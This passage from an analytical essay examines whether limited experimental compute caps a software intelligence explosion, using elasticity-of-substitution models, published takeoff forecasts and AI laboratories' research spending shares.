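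In the model's fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone are usually enough to make each doubling of AI capability quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the earlier notation, if one percent better technology raises the value of each experiment by *m* percent, research at the ceiling accelerates when φ + λ*m* is above 1, even with σ below 1 and no more computing for the laboratory.

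Taste can raise the success rate only so far. If one trial in five succeeds today, perfect selection can make successes at most five times as frequent. After that, any further gain per trial has to come from bigger successes.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, had already tried to estimate the effects of the two skills. They guessed that algorithms would improve 5 times as fast if AI systems wrote code about 100 times as fast while people still chose the experiments, and 25 times as fast if the systems also matched the best human researchers at choosing experiments. Part of the difference comes from making those choices faster, not only better. They say that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, and the 25 comes mainly from surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. They also ran the survey that produced the sixfold answer, so the two figures do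 not confirm each other.

### Do AI systems already need fewer experiments?

Researchers could test whether more intelligent thinking needs fewer experiments by giving people and AI systems the same problem and the same number of experiments, then comparing the results. Comparisons in AI research tend to fix time or money instead. A fast AI agent can then win by running many more trials than a person, so its win doesn't show that it needs fewer.

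Cunningham and colleagues summarize results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 about their models. The models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours on optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, but had low success rates on complex debugging problems. Trying many variations and keeping the best often works for optimization, whereas debugging is like searching for a faulty part, where choosing informative tests matters most. The weak debugging results are a reason to doubt that these models are especially efficient with experiments, although success rates don't measure how many tests the models ran.

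METR (2026) reports that AI agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because the returns to spending diminish faster for agents. Its examples are RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025), two sets of AI research tasks. If agents learned more from every experiment than people do, we would expect their lead to grow as both ran more experiments. However, spending covers thinking as well as experiments, and an agent's early lead may only mean that it costs less to get started. METR expects the pattern to end at some point as agents improve.

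Other studies look at the quality of ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research receive high ratings relative to human ones, while Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in both taste and execution. A high rating is a prediction that an idea will work, so AI-generated ideas would reduce the number of experiments needed only if they also succeeded more often when tested.

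In physical research, we don't know whether a team of biochemists would have had to test more recipes than GPT-5 did in the protein project, because nobody gave such a team the same robots and goal.

Virtual cell models, which use AI to predict how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes, are a more direct attempt to replace experiments. Stanford HAI (2026) reports in its annual AI Index that several major models appeared in 2025, but that researchers still have to confirm their predictions by experiment.

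Even so, such a model could reduce the number of experiments by helping researchers choose what to test. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a model picks out 100 candidates that include 15 of the 20. Testing only those 100 finds 15 working drugs and misses 5, while testing 100 candidates at random finds 2 on average. To learn whether a real model performs this well on drugs unlike those in its training data, researchers must test some of the candidates it rejected.

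## How the assumed elasticity changes takeoff models

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Takeoff models calculate how fast AI improves as it does more and more of the thinking in AI research. Most include an elasticity of substitution, σ, which in some models is between thinking and experiments, and in several others is between research tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. In models that include experiments, the experiments are trial runs on computers in AI laboratories.

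### Three conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu ask what happens once an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so the amount of AI thinking grows in step with the quality of algorithms, A. The number of human researchers, H, and the computing for experiments, E, stay fixed. With *n* for the number of copies the chips could run when A is 1, their equation for technology becomes

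$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi}\,F(H + nA,\ E)^{\lambda}$$

Whether A grows explosively depends on σ (the elasticity), φ (which is below 1 when ideas get harder to find), λ (the returns to parallel effort) and γ (the weight on computing in the production function F). If σ is 1, γ equals the share of research spending that goes to experiments.

The table gives their condition for each case, evaluated at φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. The last column shows how a further tenfold improvement in algorithms eventually affects the growth rate.

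| σ | Condition for an explosion | Left side in the example | Growth rate after a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 | falls by 68 percent |
| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.9 | falls by 21 percent |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3 | doubles |

In this example, where computing's weight is 0.5, only a σ above 1 produces an explosion. When σ is below 1, more thinking raises research output only up to a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI. When σ is 1, extra thinking always helps, but only in proportion to its weight. Lowering computing's weight to below 0.375 would then produce an explosion. When σ is above 1, thinking eventually drives research by itself and the weight no longer matters.

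Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 for computing and about zero for near-frontier experiments. These estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, so they do not show which condition applies.

### Slow explosions and accelerations that fade

The conditions describe how progress eventually behaves, but that behavior can be far off when σ is close to 1. Suppose AI does all the thinking and both inputs start with equal weight. With the example's φ and λ and a σ of 1.1, progress slows until algorithms have improved about 275-fold, and only then starts to accelerate.

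The reverse can happen when σ is just below 1. If φ is 0.7 instead of 0.5, progress accelerates at first for any σ, because thinking still has half the weight. As thinking becomes plentiful, its weight shrinks and the acceleration stops.

| σ | Progress accelerates until algorithms have improved | Fastest growth, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 1.03 |
| 0.7 | 3.3-fold | 1.06 |
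| 0.9 | 99-fold | 1.26 |
| 0.95 | 16,000-fold | 1.6 |
| 1 | without limit | no limit |

The acceleration in the first three rows is so mild that an observer might miss it. In the last row, A reaches infinity after about nine years if algorithms triple in efficiency during the first year or so, as they have done recently by some estimates. If research starts out eight times as fast, the explosion takes little more than one year. So knowing that an explosion is possible tells us little about its speed.

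### When σ links research tasks

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was an early formal model of takeoff that included growing investment in chips and gradual automation of research. According to Tadepalli, it set σ between tasks at 0.67. GATE, a model of AI automation that Epoch AI published in 2025, uses 0.61, with a range from 0.17 to 0.83. Both values are based on estimates of substitution between capital and labor, so they are among the borrowed elasticities discussed earlier.

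In a task model, σ determines how much unlimited AI labor can achieve while people still have to do some of the work. The formula for the task ceiling, with a fixed number of people, gives these limits as multiples of what the people could produce alone:

| σ between tasks | AI does half of the tasks | AI does nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (GATE, low) | 2.3 | 16 |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 5.9 | 370 |
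| 0.67 (Davidson, 2023) | 8.2 | 1,070 |
| 0.83 (GATE, high) | 59 | 760,000 |

Moving σ across GATE's range changes the last column by a factor of nearly 50,000. The choice of σ matters a great deal before full automation, but once AI can do every task, the ceiling disappears at any σ. A shortage of experiments would remain even then, so a σ of 0.6 between tasks is a much weaker claim than a σ of 0.6 between thinking and experiments.

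### Why σ hardly matters in Tadepalli's simulations

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper also uses a σ between tasks and tests its effect directly. In his model, a software intelligence explosion happens only if two returns to research both exceed 1. The efficiency return is how many times AI labor per chip doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is how many times the task ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort.

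He gets an efficiency return of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (0.92 a year in logarithms) by that of research staff (0.86). For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. The task lengths in METR's tests suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend due to more computing, he gets a capability return of 3.45 at a σ of 0.61.

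Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. In 49 percent of them, both returns exceeded 1. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data too noisy for a precise forecast.

Uncertainty about the speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, and σ for only 2 percent. The reason is visible in his formula for the capability return:

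$$r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $g_h$ is the growth rate of the time horizon, *s* is the share of that growth due to software, *k* describes how quickly long tasks become rare, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research staff. With everything else at its central value, the return rises from 1.35 at the low end of his range for σ (0) to 7.9 at the high end (0.83). This return stays above 1 across the range, and the efficiency return does not depend on σ.

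The 2 percent measures only the effect of σ on its own, and σ can matter more in combination with other inputs, especially *k*. The central estimate of *k*, 1.31, is based on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. If *k* is 0.52, the bottom of its range, the capability return is about 0.5 when σ is 0 and 1.4 when σ is 0.61.

These results don't show that experiments are unimportant. Tadepalli's σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and his model leaves out experimental computing, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A sensitivity analysis of the model therefore can't rank experimental computing against the other inputs.

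Adding experiments to the model could reduce the 49 percent to zero. If research also needs a fixed stock of experiments, and σ between experiments and thinking is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition fails in every draw, because Tadepalli assumes throughout that ideas get harder to find (φ below 1). The share might stay above zero if better algorithms also let laboratories get more out of their experiments, but the return to research for experiments would then also have to exceed 1.

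### What happens when computing enters the return to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares how fast software efficiency and the number of researchers have grown. Efficiency has probably grown faster, which in their model means AI research would accelerate after full automation. The model's only research input is researchers, so it has no σ between thinking and experiments. Its test for acceleration is the same one Whitfill and Wu derive for a σ above 1.

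Forethought treats the fixed supply of computing as a separate obstacle. It answers that better algorithms have reduced the computing that experiments need and could continue to do so. The test is right at any σ if that holds fully, as shown earlier, but too easy to pass when σ is 1 or less if it does not hold at all.

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put computing at about two thirds of AI research spending. If σ is 1, thinking, the only input that grows during a software explosion, then has a weight of one third, which divides the effective return by three. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, so progress slows instead of accelerating. If σ is below 1, the return would keep falling as thinking became more plentiful.

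Even the starting figure may be too high. These estimates come from years when computing for experiments grew quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers was due to that growth. Tadepalli reports that counting computing as an input raises the growth of research effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year. That would lower his efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. With computing held fixed and a weight of one third on thinking, the return would fall further, to 0.27.

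### A threshold for research productivity

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) ask how much each improvement in AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without further growth in computing or staff. They multiply three links of the software loop. The first is the return to research, which is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in capability from doubling algorithmic efficiency, about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is the gain in research productivity from each additional point, which would have to be at least 15 percent.

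Their comparison with experience is rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and may not have sped up engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

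The fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it describes people's work rather than research output. If thinking has half the weight in research and experimental computing stays fixed, then at a σ of 1 a fourfold increase in thinking only doubles output, a gain of 4 percent per point. At a σ of 0.5, the gain is 3 percent per point.

But the average could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the figure for those points is 19 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been strengthening. In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration a very loose first draft.

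Complementarity would weaken the feedback later. In the model, the gain per point depends on how many extra AI researchers a point is worth and on the share of research spending that pays for running them. At the top of its range, one point is worth about 35 percent more AI researchers. Even then, running AI researchers would have to take up a little over half of research spending for the feedback to sustain itself.

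That share is probably still small, but rising as laboratories hand over work to AI. If it reaches 60 percent, with the rest going to experiments whose supply is fixed, the gain is about 18 percent per point. If the amount of thinking then grows tenfold, the gain stays at 18 percent when σ is 1, but drops to about 16 percent when σ is 0.9 and 11 percent when σ is 0.7. A laboratory could therefore pass the threshold and later fall back below it.

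### Does a static function miss the feedback?

A CES function describes research at one moment, but during a takeoff, output keeps changing the inputs. A ceiling calculated from today's inputs is therefore a poor forecast. Whitfill and Wu account for the changing inputs by putting the function inside an equation where better algorithms continually increase the amount of thinking. This feedback makes σ more important. With ten times the thinking and equal weights, output is only 7 percent lower at a σ of 0.9 than at a σ of 1, but over time that difference can determine whether the acceleration fades or becomes an explosion.

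The objection is stronger if better algorithms also make experiments more valuable. If a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes each experiment *m* percent more valuable, and *m* is at most 1, the earlier condition for acceleration applies at any σ below 1. That condition is φ + λ*m* above 1, so in the example with a φ of 0.5 and a λ of 0.8, *m* must be above 0.625. Whitfill and Wu's condition for complements corresponds to an *m* of zero.

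The AI Futures Project's current model relies on this kind of feedback, from better research taste. Because the model treats coding and computing for experiments as complements, σ between them mainly affects how fast research goes, while how taste improves determines whether research keeps accelerating. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model does not include an explosion caused by superhuman taste.

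There is some evidence that *m* is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. But a win rate does not measure how much more a laboratory learns from each trial. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, trials that use less compute may not help either, because better algorithms also increase the effective size of frontier models. Measuring *m* would settle more of this dispute than another estimate of σ from past prices.

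### Whether, how fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model three features of takeoff separately: how much research speeds up when AI first takes over, whether it then accelerates, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They combine thinking and computing for experiments with an elasticity (σ) of 1 and equal weights. They call this an important assumption but do not vary it.

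Their scenario begins with the same AI workforce as in Forethought's interviews, 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast. After allowing for duplicated work among the copies, this gives about 231 times as much thinking. With a σ of 1, software then improves about 15 (√231) times as fast as before. They also consult surveys and other estimates, and settle on a speedup of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

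Their median return to research is 1.2, which already gives thinking a weight of one half. If that weight describes the mix of thinking and experiment before AI takes over the research, a σ below 1 lowers the return as soon as the AI researchers arrive. The table shows how their calculation changes.

| σ | Speed after AI takes over | Highest possible speed | Return to research after AI takes over |
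|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 512 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 15 | none | 1.2 |

Whether progress accelerates is the most sensitive of the three outcomes to σ. At the median return, research slows down from the moment AI takes over if σ is below about 0.94. At a return of 3.6, the top of the range, the threshold is about 0.75.

Speed is less sensitive to σ, since a σ of 0.9 still allows a tenfold jump. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so this requires software to improve at least six times as fast as it has recently. Research that starts at ten times the old speed and slows steadily to twice the old speed over the year would just be enough, even though it never accelerates. But with a σ of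 0.7, research can reach at most five times the old speed, which makes the outcome impossible. Compressing three years into one requires a σ of at least 0.72. Compressing ten years into one, which they give about a 20 percent chance, requires at least 0.81.

The simulations' wide range for the initial speed-up covers part of this uncertainty, because a σ of 0.5 would produce a speed-up of 2. However, the simulations let research accelerate from there, while at a σ of 0.5 the speed-up could never exceed 2.

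The need to train each new model also causes delay, but it makes less difference. The results barely change if laboratories use some of their software gains to shorten training runs.

σ affects how long software takes to reach its limits, but not where those limits are. Davidson and Houlden guess, based mainly on comparisons with human learning, that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before reaching them, and they describe this as a massive uncertainty. The middle of their range corresponds to 11 years of recent AI progress, or 22 years of progress from software alone. At a constant 15 times the old speed, those 22 years of progress would take about a year and a half. With a σ of 0.7, they would take at least 4.4 years, even with unlimited thinking from the first day, unless the company obtained more computing power or learned more from each experiment.

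## Cost shares as a sign of complementarity

In Davidson and Houlden's calculation, lowering σ from 1 to 0.9 turns an accelerating software explosion into one that slows down. Regressions are not yet precise enough to distinguish such close values, but research budgets may offer a simpler sign. As thinking gets cheaper, experiments' share of research spending should rise if σ is below 1 and fall if σ is above 1.

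### The prediction

Multiplying each quantity in the price-ratio equation by its price gives the ratio of spending, where *k* is a constant:

$$\frac{p_E E}{p_T T} = k\left(\frac{p_E}{p_T}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

Suppose a laboratory spends equal amounts on thinking and experiments, and the price of thinking then falls by a factor of 100. The ratio of spending on experiments to spending on thinking is multiplied by 100 to the power 1 − σ. If σ is 0.7, the laboratory now spends about four dollars on experiments for every dollar on thinking, and if σ is 1.3, it spends about 25 cents. The table gives experiments' share of spending after price falls of different sizes.

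| σ | Thinking at half the price | At a tenth | At a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 56% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 9% | 1% |

Cost shares change much more visibly than output does. When the price of thinking halves, experiments' share goes to 59 percent if σ is 0.5 and to 33 percent if σ is 2.

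The formula uses the price of all the thinking a project needs. If AI does half of that thinking for almost nothing and people must do the other half, the price of thinking only halves, however cheap the AI is. With a σ of 0.7, experiments' share would then rise from 50 to 55 percent. Forecasters therefore can't use the thousandfold fall in the price of language models' output directly in the formula.

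Only a change in the share, compared with a change in relative prices, is evidence about σ. A high share alone is not evidence of complementarity. Experiments might take 80 percent of a field's budget because thinking has become cheap and σ is 0.7, or because the field has always needed expensive machines.

### Spending at AI laboratories

The most detailed recent figures come from AI companies, whose experiments are computational. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Press reports put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure. About $500 million of the total paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90 percent went to experiments, the production of artificial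 training data and similar work. The press reports relied on documents shown to investors in September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6 percent of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Their share of the arithmetic would be higher, because final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, but a cost share should be measured in money.

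The ceiling formula needs experiments' share of all research spending, so using 90 percent would be a mistake. That figure is their share of computing, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that research spending also includes salaries. OpenAI's accounts allow a rough correction. According to TechSpot, the company's total research and development expense was $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* traces the 2025 accounts to the journalist Ed Zitron and says the Financial Times confirmed his figures.

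| OpenAI's research and development | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total expense | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Computing, lower figure | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| Computing, higher figure | $5 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Computing's share | 51–64% | 47–55% |

The lower figure for 2024 leaves out Epoch AI's doubling of the research cost. For 2025, the lower figure is a projection that Epoch AI cites. The higher one is what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development, according to Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year*. This higher figure may leave out payments to other suppliers and include costs other than computing.

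Excluding final training runs, computing made up between 48 and 62 percent of research spending in 2024, so experiments' share was probably around half. It is unclear whether computing's share has risen or fallen over time, because it fell from 64 to 47 percent on one choice of figures and rose from 51 to 55 percent on another.

Anthropic's figures don't settle the question either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Even if all of that had paid for researchers, computing would have been 59 percent of research costs.

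More detail came in October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the filing that spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later. Total research and development expense also rose about fivefold, so computing's share of it barely changed, though the rounded figures could hide a shift of several percentage points.

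### Thinking that runs on chips

Computing's share of costs can stay steady even when the way the computing is used changes greatly. The "internal use" in Anthropic's figures includes running its Claude models for its own staff. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, so Anthropic's computing bill now includes work it once paid for through salaries.

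The same shift explains why the share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. This computing counts as thinking, because the model does programming that a researcher would otherwise do. OpenAI's announcement therefore describes rapid growth in spending on thinking, within a category that outsiders tend to count as spending on experiments.

How much this matters depends on the starting share, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) does not give. That share cannot have been above 1 percent, since a share cannot grow beyond 100 percent. Suppose a laboratory spends 40 percent of its research budget on salaries, all for thinking, and 60 percent on computing.

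| AI coding's share of computing at the start | Share after 100-fold growth | Thinking's share of the whole budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 40.6% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 46% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 70% |

All three rows are consistent with the announcement. In the first row, the budget has barely changed, and in the last, thinking has become the larger expense.

OpenAI also reports that its internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process), grew about 22-fold over the same period. Coding's share of research computing grew more than four times as much. Researchers may have adopted agents faster than other staff, or each token may have needed more computing. OpenAI may also have moved some of this work onto its research chips, in which case part of the growth would be existing work counted under a new label. The company cautions that such adoption figures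 don't measure research progress on their own.

Even a confirmed rise in thinking's share would not prove that σ is above 1. A laboratory that starts using AI agents usually keeps its researchers, so for a while it pays for both. If σ is below 1, thinking's share could rise during that period and then fall as the laboratory hires fewer people or spends its savings on experiments. Six months is too short to distinguish this temporary overlap from lasting substitution.

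### Wages and equipment in other research

Statistical offices usually divide research spending into labor, other running costs and capital, and these categories only partly match thinking and experiment. Labor accounts for 70 percent of American research spending, but if technicians' manual work were a fifth of the wage bill, for example, thinking would account for only 56 percent.

Testing the prediction would take several decades of data, and equipment's share would be expected to move in the opposite direction from the one predicted for AI. Before AI, the price of thinking was researchers' pay, while equipment kept getting cheaper relative to other goods. If equipment starts at 15 percent of spending, as in university physics, and pay doubles relative to the price of equipment, equipment's share falls to 11 percent with a σ of 0.5 and rises to 20 percent with a σ of 1.5. A long decline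 in equipment's share would therefore point to complements before AI, but to substitutes once AI had made thinking cheaper relative to equipment.

Official categories will also become harder to use as laboratories adopt AI. A biology department that buys access to an AI model will probably record it as software or a purchased service. Labor's share of the budget then falls, as it would under complementarity, even if the department runs no more experiments than before.

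### What else moves the shares

The table shows how the apparent experiment share of the earlier laboratory, which spends 60 percent on experiments and 40 percent on thinking, could change for reasons unrelated to σ. The last column gives the conclusion an observer would draw if they knew that AI had made thinking cheaper and attributed the whole change to that.

| Change | Apparent experiment share | Mistaken conclusion |
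|---|---|---|
| Chips cost 50 percent more and the laboratory uses as many as before | 69% | Complements |
| Half of the thinking moves from staff to AI at the same cost, and the accounts count all computing as experiments | 80% | Complements |
| Pay doubles for the same researchers | 43% | Substitutes |
| Equipment costs half as much and the laboratory buys no more of it | 43% | Substitutes |
| The laboratory copies a rival's findings and runs a third fewer experiments | 50% | Substitutes |

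Chips have been scarce. Anthropic states in its filing that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. According to the investment research firm Sacra, the company spent $18.8 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, and blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term capacity. A company in that position pays more for each experiment and cannot choose its preferred mix. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so this year's bill partly reflects last year's forecasts.

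Competition for a few famous researchers has the opposite effect, because when companies outbid each other for the same people, spending on thinking rises while the amount of thinking stays the same. Pay in company shares makes this worse, because its recorded cost can depend on the share price. An economist could correct for these pay increases by comparing the pay of researchers with similar experience from year to year, but that requires more detail than a total wage bill provides.

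Falling equipment prices matter because the formula depends only on the price of thinking relative to experiments. If AI cuts the price of thinking to a tenth and better instruments do the same for experiments, the shares stay the same at any σ. In an AI laboratory, better algorithms can lower both prices at once, and a constant share is then no evidence that σ is close to 1.

Laboratories also change what they study. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' results, for instance by training on a leading model's output. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share also depends on its products. It drops from 22.6 percent to about 12 percent without the video models, and Denain and Wu consider the 12 percent figure a lower bound because they could not remove those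 models' other research costs. A company that moved from video to text could change its spending pattern a great deal while the price of thinking stayed the same.

A shift to research on reinforcement learning also blurs the boundary between thinking and experiment. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so much of the computing goes to running the model instead of adjusting it. Accounts that treat all running of models as thinking would misclassify these trials, which are part of the experiment.

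### A series that would work

Most of these problems come from categories that are too broad. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish their spending over time on staff, computing for experiments, and running AI for research. They found no data on the last category. They also want staff numbers split by seniority and role, and total research spending along with a price index for research inputs, since no standard index suits AI research.

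For the test described here, an AI company would need to report five things:

- pay for research staff
- chip-hours used by AI systems that do research work
- chip-hours used for trial runs, sorted by the size of the run
- chip-hours used for final training runs
- the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks, such as finding the faults in a given group of programs, to the same standard each time

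The last item tracks the price of thinking. A similar index for experiments would record the cost of repeating a fixed set of trial runs. Sorting trials by size would show whether near-frontier experiments take a growing share of costs even if experiments as a whole do not.

AI researchers and trial runs use the same chips, so a chip shortage raises the cost of both equally. Once AI does most of the thinking, the split of chip-hours between them depends on how much thinking or experiment a chip-hour provides, and no longer on its price.

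Annual figures would be too infrequent. OpenAI's 100-fold change took six months, and daily AI output per active researcher more than doubled during internal testing of a single new model. Quarterly reports with fixed definitions would be frequent enough to distinguish a brief overlap of staff and AI from a lasting shift. Companies listed on American stock exchanges already publish quarterly accounts, so the extra work would mainly be labelling what each chip is doing.

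Annual figures would be enough for physical research, where grants and buildings tie up money for years. A funding agency could ask laboratories each year how much they spend on desk work, bench work, AI services, supplies and instrument time. Following the same laboratories and fields would prevent changes of subject from being mistaken for changes in method.

Suppose such a series showed the price of thinking falling tenfold over two years, while the price of experiments stayed the same and experiments' share of costs rose from 50 to 67 percent. The formula would give a σ of about 0.7. If the price index were so rough that the true fall could be anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold, σ would lie between 0.57 and 0.77. That range is too wide to determine the height of the ceiling, but it would still show that the inputs were complements.
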